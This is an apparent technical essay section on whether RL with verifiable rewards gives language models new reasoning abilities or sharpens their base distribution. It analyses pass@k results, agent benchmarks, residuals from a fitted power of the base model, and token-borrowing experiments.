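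Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the ProRL team reports solutions that sampling from the base model does not reach. The largest gains are on tasks where the base model initially struggled.

Such a conclusion depends heavily on the number of attempts, as Wu and colleagues' tests of ProRL on Reasoning Gym show. Reasoning Gym is a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check. The table gives the percentage of questions solved, first by the base model and then by ProRL.

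| Task | 1 attempt | 256 attempts | Largest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0 / 18 | 36 / 100 | 100 / 100 (8,192) |
| Graph colouring, hard | 12 / 96 | 90 / 100 | 100 / 100 (2,048) |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 / 88 | 29 / 100 | 90 / 100 (4,096) |
| Boxnet | 2 / 10 | 21 / 33 | 35 / 49 (16,384) |
| Leg counting | 4 / 28 | 32 / 30 | 40 / 30 (1,024) |
| Family relationships | 14 / 84 | 90 / 86 | 100 / 88 (1,024) |

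With 256 attempts, ProRL appears to greatly expand what the model can solve on the dice task, but the difference disappears with 8,192. The result is similar on hard graph colouring. ProRL made a correct answer on the first attempt eight times as likely, but on questions that the base model could already solve. The advantage persists with more attempts on 20-vertex graph colouring, boxnet (whose answers are structured lists) and arc_1d (which uses rows of digits). Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could already do the separate steps of these tasks but rarely combined them correctly.

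The results on the 20-vertex task are hard to reconcile with sharpening. The base model solved 41% of the questions within 1,024 attempts, which implies that its success rate on a typical question was around one in a thousand or lower. ProRL solved 88% on the first attempt. Raising the success rates to a power could not produce this increase. Raising the probabilities of complete outputs to a power could, but only if the rare correct solutions were individually much more likely than the wrong ones. The chess model's tail discovery is a more direct counterexample, at least for moves, because the researchers could compare all the legal moves.

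Other studies report gains after changing how RL treats hard problems. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, because they all receive the same score. If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight answers will be all wrong. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then continued with GRPO. Across five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is not evidence about RL alone, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model.

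*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective rather than using a teacher. Its model solved every AIME 2025 problem that the base and GRPO-trained models solved, plus three that neither did. Three is a notable share of the competition's 30 problems, but still a small number. The paper also reports that its method raised pass@k above the base model's in most settings, even at very large k, especially when training did not go on too long.

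Higher coverage does not require a new kind of solution, however. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* derives the optimum of training that rewards pass@k directly. This is still a reward tilt, but with β replaced for each prompt by

β / (k (1 − s)^(k−1))

where s is the trained model's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4, this multiplies the reward by about 3.9 on a prompt with a success rate of 1%, and by 0.004 on one with a success rate of 90%. Training therefore concentrates on hard prompts. The correct solutions to each prompt still keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model.

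### Tasks with tools and many steps

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining data. Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and responds to the results, are a better place to look for new abilities because a base model has seen far fewer examples of them.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, from October 2026, compared 14 pairs of pretrained and post-trained models on three agent benchmarks, with 128 attempts per task. The post-trained models usually won with one attempt, but many of the pretrained models overtook them when given more attempts. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the pretrained version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters solved over 85% of the tasks within 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. It took the lead after about three attempts. The pretrained version of the 4-billion-parameter model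 had not overtaken its post-trained counterpart by 128 attempts.

Post-training also pushed success rates toward 0% and 100%. The share of WebShop tasks that the 31-billion-parameter model solved in some attempts but not others fell from 87.6% to 30.0%. The share it always solved rose from zero to 26.0%, and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. Raising the success and failure rates to a power α and renormalizing them would have a similar effect. With α = 4, an 80% success rate becomes 99.6% and a 20% rate becomes 0.4%. But any training that makes a model repeat one approach to each task would also push success rates toward 0% or 100%.

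The "tax" in the title is the difference between the two models in a score that measures how much further attempts help. For K attempts, the score is the average over k, from 1 to K − 1, of

(pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The tax was positive in 36 of 42 comparisons at K = 128, but coverage may not have fallen in all 36. If the base model has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@2 of 75%, and the tuned model has 70% and 75%, both solve the same share of tasks in two attempts. The tax is still positive, because the base model's score for two attempts is 0.5 and the tuned model's is 0.17.

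The comparison also does not isolate the effect of RL. The models' developers have not fully disclosed their training methods, and post-training may have included fine-tuning on examples. Only the pretrained models received a special prompt and more tolerant handling of tool calls, which raised pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49%, averaged over eight of them. The same help made the post-trained models worse, which is a reason to leave it out, but the two groups were still tested under different conditions. The main comparison also switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning where possible.

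A smaller experiment in the same work isolates RL better. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the puzzle game Sokoban with PPO, an older RL algorithm. Pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. Raising the sampling temperature on hard puzzles during training avoided much of this loss, with pass@128 at 69.7%, and increased pass@1 to 61.1%.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report the opposite result with the same starting model. They used GRPO to train it to answer questions with a search tool, then gave the original and tuned models 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of interaction per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the tuned model solved five that the original did not and missed one that the original solved. The counts were the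 same on 100 questions whose searches were independent. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the tuned model gained three and lost three.

The numbers are small. If the models were equally capable, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, which would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The 64 failures rule out only success rates above 4.6%, so the base model might solve some of the "new" questions with more attempts. Zhai and colleagues themselves attribute the gains to RL giving more weight to strategies the base model already had, and to better use of retrieved information.

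### Guessing, contamination and cut-off answers

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. This favours the model with more varied answers, which is usually the base. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the tuned model to 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the tuned model for 4 of 6. The base model also overtook the tuned model in programming when both had enough attempts, and guessing a program that passes all the tests is practically impossible.

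These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole crossover, but they cover few problems. Tu and colleagues cite work in which RLVR's advantage often grows when a solution counts only if it has valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

Contamination, meaning that test problems appeared in the training data, can make the gain from RL look smaller or larger than it is. If the base model saw a problem during pretraining, it may recall the answer in one of its many attempts, which hides a real gain. If the RL data contained the problem or a close variant, memorisation can look like a new ability. Tu and colleagues recommend treating contaminated benchmarks as tests of memory. They also warn against comparing a tuned model's score over many samples with a base model's score from one sample, since the extra attempts alone can produce the difference.

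Length limits usually put the model that writes longer answers at a disadvantage, as Yang found for ProRL's starting model. On AIME 2024, that model averaged 16,363 tokens per answer and ProRL averaged 7,786, so a limit of 16,384 tokens, which Yue and colleagues used for other models, would cut off many of the starting model's answers. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. They also rewrote the rules for extracting answers in Reasoning Gym because the base model often used the wrong format, whereas ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data.

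Top-p sampling can reduce a token's probability to zero. Wu and colleagues used the same settings as Yue and colleagues, which discard the least likely tokens once the others add up to 95%. If a correct solution needs a token that the base model gives a probability of 4%, and another token has the remaining 96%, these settings remove the correct token, and no number of attempts would find that solution. A tuned model that raised the token's probability to 20% would then seem to produce a new solution, although unaltered sampling from the base model would pick that token one time in 25.

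## What do the deviations from a power reveal?

Pass@k can show that a tuned model has gained or lost answers, but not what training favoured in the outputs themselves. To find out, a researcher can subtract the best-fitting power of the base from the tuned model's log-probability and examine what remains for each output. This remainder is the residual:

e(y) = log q(y | x) − α log p(y | x) + log Z(α, x)

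If the tuned model is an exact power with exponent α, the residual is zero for every output. A residual of +3 nats means that the tuned model generates an output about 20 times as often as the fitted power would, and −3 nats means about one twentieth as often. The average residual over the tuned model's samples equals KL(q ‖ p_α), which measures the part of the change that the power misses. A researcher who can't estimate log Z can leave it out and centre the residuals within each prompt.

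### The residual of a reward tilt

At the optimum of KL-regularised RL, log q equals log p + r/β minus a constant for the prompt. Suppose that a straight line in log p predicts part of the reward:

r(y) = a + b log p(y) + u(y)

Here a and b come from a least-squares fit over outputs to one prompt, and u is what the fit leaves over. Substituting this into the optimum gives

log q(y) = (1 + b/β) log p(y) + u(y)/β + constant

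Least squares makes u uncorrelated with log p, so regressing log q on log p gives the exponent α = 1 + b/β as the slope and u/β as the residual. The exponent includes the part of the reward that base likelihood predicts, and the residual is the rest of the reward divided by β. The residual is zero only if the reward is exactly linear in log p, which is the condition for q to be a power of p.

The same algebra can turn any tuned model into the optimum of some reward. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) uses a result by Rafailov and colleagues to define a "secret" reward, β(log q − log p + log Z_r), for models trained without an explicit reward function. Even a model whose parameters were randomly damaged would have such a reward. A large residual is therefore evidence that training rewarded something in particular only if it matches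 a property of the outputs that a researcher measured separately.

### A correctness reward that looks like an exponent of 2

An exponent well above 1 does not prove sharpening either. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A to D, and training multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 9 relative to the wrong ones. This is the optimum for a reward of 1 or 0 with β = 0.455, since e^(1/0.455) is about 9. The last column gives the residual from the fitted line.

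| Answer | Correct | p | q | log p | log q | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.4 | 0.621 | −0.916 | −0.477 | 0.51 |
| B | no | 0.3 | 0.052 | −1.204 | −2.962 | −1.40 |
| C | yes | 0.2 | 0.310 | −1.609 | −1.170 | 1.20 |
| D | no | 0.1 | 0.017 | −2.303 | −4.060 | −0.31 |

In the tuned model, A is still exactly twice as likely as C, and B is still exactly three times as likely as D. The slope is therefore 1 among the correct answers and 1 among the wrong ones, so tuning has not sharpened the distribution within either group. A regression on all four answers, however, gives a slope of 1.99 and an R² of 0.53, which on their own would suggest that the tuned model is a noisy square of the base. The slope is near 2 only because the correct answers are, on average, more likely under the base model than the wrong ones.

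The KL fit is also misleading. It gives an exponent of 1.74, but its explained share is only 13%. The residuals suggest the cause, as they are positive for both correct answers and negative for both wrong ones.

The residuals still understate the effect of correctness, because the fitted exponent already accounts for part of it. They differ by 1.71 nats on average between correct and wrong answers, whereas the true gap is log 9, or 2.20 nats. Regressing log q on both log p and correctness avoids this problem and gives a slope of exactly 1 and a gap of 2.20 nats.

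If B and D are the correct answers instead, the same reward gives a pooled slope of about 0.01. An analyst would conclude that training had flattened the model almost completely, although again neither group has changed internally. In general, the pooled slope for a correctness reward is

1 + G k(1 − k) d / σ²

where G is the gap in nats that training created between correct and wrong outputs, k is the share of correct outputs in the regression, d is their average advantage in base log-likelihood, and σ² is the variance of log p over all the outputs.

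For long solutions, the effect is smaller unless the gap is very large. If half the solutions are correct, σ is 10 nats, and the correct ones are 5 nats likelier on average, each nat of gap adds 0.0125 to the slope. A gap of 1.4 nats then gives a slope of only 1.02, while a gap of 50 nats, the optimum for β = 0.02, gives 1.63.

### Where likely answers are right

Whether the effect of a correctness reward can be mistaken for that of an exponent thus depends on how strongly an answer's likelihood correlates with its correctness. *When are likely answers right?* measured this correlation in models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks. The researchers divided each model's answers to a benchmark into ten equal groups by log-probability and compared each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. On MATH500, the correlation for Qwen3-8B-Base was positive and almost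 perfect. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the correlation was negative for the base models. Averaging within groups makes correlations look stronger than they are for individual answers, but rank correlations computed without grouping had the same pattern.

However, these correlations compare answers to different prompts, and testing the power claim requires comparing answers to the same prompt. The study also sampled 32 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and calculated a separate correlation for each prompt. These per-prompt correlations were scattered symmetrically around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where the average was positive. They tended to be higher for prompts that the model answered correctly more often, though with a lot of overlap. Sampling at such a low temperature narrows the range of log-likelihoods, so the correlations might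 be stronger at an ordinary temperature.

MATH500 is also the benchmark on which Karan and Du found that power sampling and GRPO have similar accuracy. The same study gives an identity that helps explain the match. As α rises, the average of any quantity f under the power distribution changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f with log p. When f is correctness, this means that sharpening raises accuracy only on prompts where correct outputs tend to be more likely than incorrect ones. On those prompts, sharpening and a correctness reward both raise accuracy and give a slope above 1.

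The two explanations predict different results in other cases. If B and D are the correct answers in the four-answer example, squaring the base distribution lowers accuracy from 40% to 33%, while the correctness reward raises it to 86%.

This suggests a test:

1. Score outputs to many prompts under both models, and mark each output as correct or wrong.
2. For each prompt, regress correctness on log p. Call the slope b.
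3. For the same outputs, regress log q on log p to get the apparent exponent.
4. Plot the apparent exponent against b, with one point per prompt.

If the tuned model is a power of its base, the points lie on a flat line at α. If it's the optimum for a correctness reward, they lie on a line with slope G in b that passes through 1 at b = 0. A mixture of the two gives a rising line that passes through the true exponent at b = 0.

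The prompts need to cover a wide range of b, and MATH500 alone may not. Adding IFEval would help only if training also rewarded correct answers on instruction-following tasks, because a model trained only on mathematics may have no gap to detect on IFEval. Harder mathematics problems might be a better addition, because the correlations tend to be lower on prompts the model often gets wrong.

### How to read a residual

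Correctness, length, format and style could each explain a residual. A regression can include all of them, along with log p and a constant for each prompt. Each property's coefficient then estimates how many nats training added to the log probability for a correct answer, an extra token, a heading or a particular phrase, holding the rest fixed. The effect of length is the hardest to separate from the exponent, so the sample needs answers of similar length but different likelihood, and the reverse.

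A sample from the tuned model alone cannot show how much tuning favored a property that every output shares. If RL made the opening "Alright" 7 nats likelier in Zhang and colleagues' model, for instance, it added 7 nats to every output that begins this way, and the constant for the prompt absorbs them. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to include base-model outputs that begin differently.

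A correlation across individual outputs can change sign when the outputs are averaged in batches. Tan and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers in each of 25 sampling settings from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned on human preferences. Across individual answers, reward rose with base log-likelihood, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Across averages of large resampled batches, the correlation was −0.93. The sign changes because the tuned model's log-likelihood, log q, equals the base log-likelihood, log p, plus r/β minus a constant, where r is the reward. The average of log q over a large sample from the tuned model is nearly fixed, so a batch with a higher average log p must have a lower average reward. The correlation of 0.38 comes from answers to 1,000 different prompts, so it doesn't show that reward rises with likelihood among answers to the same prompt.

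The residuals from the regression are worth checking for clustering by prompt. Under an ideal correctness reward, the gap between correct and wrong outputs is 1/β on every prompt. If the gap is large in algebra and absent in geometry, the cause could be the training data or uneven transfer of the skill. GRPO also creates such variation, because dividing by each group's standard deviation enlarges the difference most when nearly all or nearly none of the answers are correct.

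Clusters by position are harder to interpret. The residual is a sum over tokens, so a researcher can plot how much each position contributes. But individual tokens have nonzero contributions even under an exact power. Let L(s) be the lookahead factor for the continuations of the text s. For an exact power, a token that extends s to s′ contributes

log q(s′ | s) − α log p(s′ | s) = log L(s′) − log L(s)

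Adding these up over an output cancels every term except the first and last. Since L is Z before the first token and 1 after the last, every output has the same total, −log Z. In the earlier two-token example with α = 2, the contributions are 1.04 nats and then 0 for the output ab, and 0.35 and then 0.69 for ba, so both total 1.04. Uneven contributions are therefore evidence against a power only if complete outputs have different totals.

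Finally, part of any residual is specific to one training run. To estimate that part, a researcher can train the same base model twice with different random seeds, score the same outputs under both tuned models, and correlate the residuals within each prompt. If the residuals have the same standard deviation in both runs and a correlation of 0.6, about 60% of their variance repeats and 40% is specific to one run. Any error in the base model's scores enters both residuals and inflates the correlation, so each run needs independently computed base scores. Only the part that repeats might be something the model learned, and even that may come from the optimiser, like GRPO's rank bias, instead of the reward.

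### Borrowing tokens from the tuned model

A regression can identify what changed in the outputs, but not which changes made the model more accurate. Zhang and colleagues investigated this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by altering the base model's text as it wrote. Their main method, RL-REPLACE, gives Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version the same text at every step and compares their most probable next tokens. If they match, the method samples from the base model at temperature 0.6. Otherwise, it uses the GRPO-trained model's top token.

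The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. The table gives results on 120 AIME problems with 16 attempts each. The last column is the share of the RL model's pass@1 gain that each method recovered.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 | 51% |
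| RL-REPLACE | 18.4 | 43.3 | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 | 100% |

On MATH-500, RL-REPLACE recovered 107% of the gain for this model, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B. Power sampling with α = 4 recovered 18%, 19% and 27%, respectively. Most of the useful change therefore appears to be in the residual. But the power sampler doesn't reach its target distribution, and the comparison covers only one exponent, so the low recovery doesn't directly measure how much of the gain a true power would explain.

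Borrowing only a few tokens can change the answers substantially. RL-REPLACE responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's average and close to the RL model's, because each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it. The token-swap results in *Sparse but Critical* agree with this.

The third row of the table is the most informative control for sharpening. It locates the disagreements in the same way but inserts the base model's top-ranked token, as extreme sharpening of single tokens would. These tokens added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, whereas the RL model's tokens added 5.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from tokens that the base model did not rank first. A power of whole outputs could still give those tokens the highest probability because of the lookahead factor, so the result is stronger evidence against token-level sharpening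 than against the strict claim.

The locations of the changes do not distinguish the explanations. Zhang and colleagues marked the 10% of positions where the two models' distributions differed most and tried to predict them from the base model alone. Measures of its uncertainty, such as entropy, ranked a marked position above an unmarked one 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a token's position in the response gave 55% to 57%. A power and a correctness reward both predict this pattern, since neither can change the distribution much where one token is already almost certain.

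The effect of "Alright" shows that format can affect accuracy. Its exact size is uncertain, because repeated evaluations of the unchanged base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. Even so, a residual that a regression assigns to style may be relevant to reasoning.

The opposite mistake is to credit a word because it became more frequent during training, when the word itself may not be what helps. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, so a regression would probably give this word a positive coefficient. Yet when a fixed rule forced the base model to write "Wait" at formulaic section headings, accuracy fell to 4.5%, so where a word appears seems to matter more than the word itself. In 38 successful RL-REPLACE responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about 75% of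 the replacements that changed the text were ordinary content words, and only 2% were opening or pause words.

RL-REPLACE also gained accuracy without losing as much variety as the RL model. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Choosing the base or RL model at random for each whole response, in proportions that matched RL-REPLACE's single-attempt accuracy, solved only 61.5%. Across 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, RL-REPLACE 9.7 and the RL model 3.2.

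Under the strict claim, α controls both how accurate the model is and how concentrated its outputs are, so training could not change one without the other. The results suggest that RL made at least two changes here, and that a hybrid can adopt one while avoiding much of the other. The hybrid runs both models at every step, so it is not a more efficient or better version of either.

### Training for likelihood or for correctness

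Mittal and colleagues varied the training objective instead of the text. They used the same RL procedure with four objectives: correct answers alone, base likelihood alone, a power of the base, and a power of the base tilted by a correctness reward. The optimum of the last objective is proportional to p^α exp(r/β). "Base" here means the starting model, which was already instruction-tuned.

The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems that two models with about 3 billion parameters solved in one attempt. The first number in each cell is from the end of training (500 steps), and the second is from an earlier checkpoint chosen for its performance.

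| Objective | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3 | 38.2 |
| Correctness | 66.9 / 66.8 | 51.5 / 51.5 |
| Base likelihood | 19.6 / 63.5 | 1.9 / 40.9 |
| Power, α = 1.25 | 61.7 / 62.4 | 38.5 / 43.3 |
| Power, α = 2 | 61.3 / 63.1 | 17.6 / 44.6 |
| Power, α = 4 | 19.8 / 63.4 | 9.2 / 39.9 |
| Power, α = 4, with correctness (β = 0.0001) | 65.6 / 66.1 | 50.2 / 50.1 |

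Training for likelihood improved both models' performance at first and then severely damaged it. The models learned to stop early, as in the collapse of Power-RLOO. Optimisation had not failed, because in a similar run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the likelihood reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. When Mittal and colleagues ignored the end marker and generated and scored responses of a fixed length, the final accuracies for the likelihood objective were 60.0% and 44.5%.

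A residual that rises steeply with length may come from an exponent that is too large rather than from a reward for long answers. Suppose the base model assigns a log-probability of −120 nats to a long solution and −10 nats to a short reply, and tuning leaves their relative probability unchanged. If an analyst assumes that α is 4, the fitted power widens the difference from 110 to 440 nats, so the solution's residual is 330 nats higher than the reply's.

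The last row of the table shows why accuracy reveals so little about the exponent. With β = 0.0001, the reward for a correct answer contributes 10,000 nats at the optimum, which exceeds almost any difference in likelihood. Qwen's final accuracy with this reward was 66.9%, 66.7%, 66.4% and 65.6% for α = 1, 1.25, 2 and 4. At the optimum, these models would still differ greatly in how they divide probability among correct answers. The exponent would appear in the slope among correct outputs, and the reward in the gap between correct and wrong ones.

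Mild sharpening did better on harder problems. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, training towards a power with α = 1.25 raised pass@1 from 29.5% to 35.2% on AIME 2024, from 27.6% to 28.3% on AIME 2025 and from 9.4% to 15.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Training for correctness reached 40.9%, 32.2% and 16.6%. The power recovered between about 15% and 80% of the gain from training for correctness. Each competition has so few problems that the exact shares are unreliable, but sharpening may explain a substantial part of the improvement on some tasks and very little on others.

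### Other sources of residual

A residual can also arise because training stopped before reaching the optimum. The coefficient on correctness then measures how far training has progressed and can't be used to calculate β. Fitting the same regression at several checkpoints would show whether the coefficients have settled. A plateau in accuracy doesn't show this, because probability can keep moving among equally correct outputs. In Zhang and colleagues' run, training accuracy levelled off after about 150 steps, but the checkpoint they used came from step 460.

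Generalisation error is another source of deviation, because training scores only a tiny sample of the possible outputs. Zhang and colleagues used 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem. If their dataset had about 17,000 problems, as its name suggests, the model tried each problem about 28 times in 460 steps. Training never rewarded or penalised nearly all of the outputs that a researcher might score later. If the correctness gap is 5 nats on training problems and 2 on new ones, the difference reflects limited transfer, not a different reward. Researchers need the training problems to compare the two groups, and they also need the saved training outputs to separate sampled from unsampled answers.

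The prompt format can create a similar mismatch. The same RL model trained on prompts that required a final line beginning "Answer:", but the evaluation prompts required a boxed answer. Residuals measured with the evaluation prompts would therefore partly reflect how well the training carried over to a new format.

The largest error may come from using the wrong reference model. Suppose developers fine-tuned a pretrained model p into p′ and then used RL to turn p′ into q. If a researcher compares q with p, the difference is

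log q − α log p = (log q − α log p′) + α (log p′ − log p)

The last term is everything that fine-tuning changed, multiplied by the exponent. If fine-tuning made a phrase 7 nats more likely, this term would add 9.1 nats to the residual at α = 1.3, even if RL had no effect on the phrase. The term would be large in the chess study, where fine-tuning favoured different moves from pretraining. Comparing Mittal and colleagues' tuned models with the original pretrained versions, instead of the instruction-tuned ones, would cause the same problem.

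Some training runs have no single reference, such as ProRL, which resets its reference periodically. If every stage between resets reached its optimum with the same reward and the same β, n stages would add n r/β to the original log-probabilities. This would widen the gap between correct and wrong outputs n times as much as one stage would. A researcher who knew β but didn't know about the resets would overestimate the reward by a factor of n.
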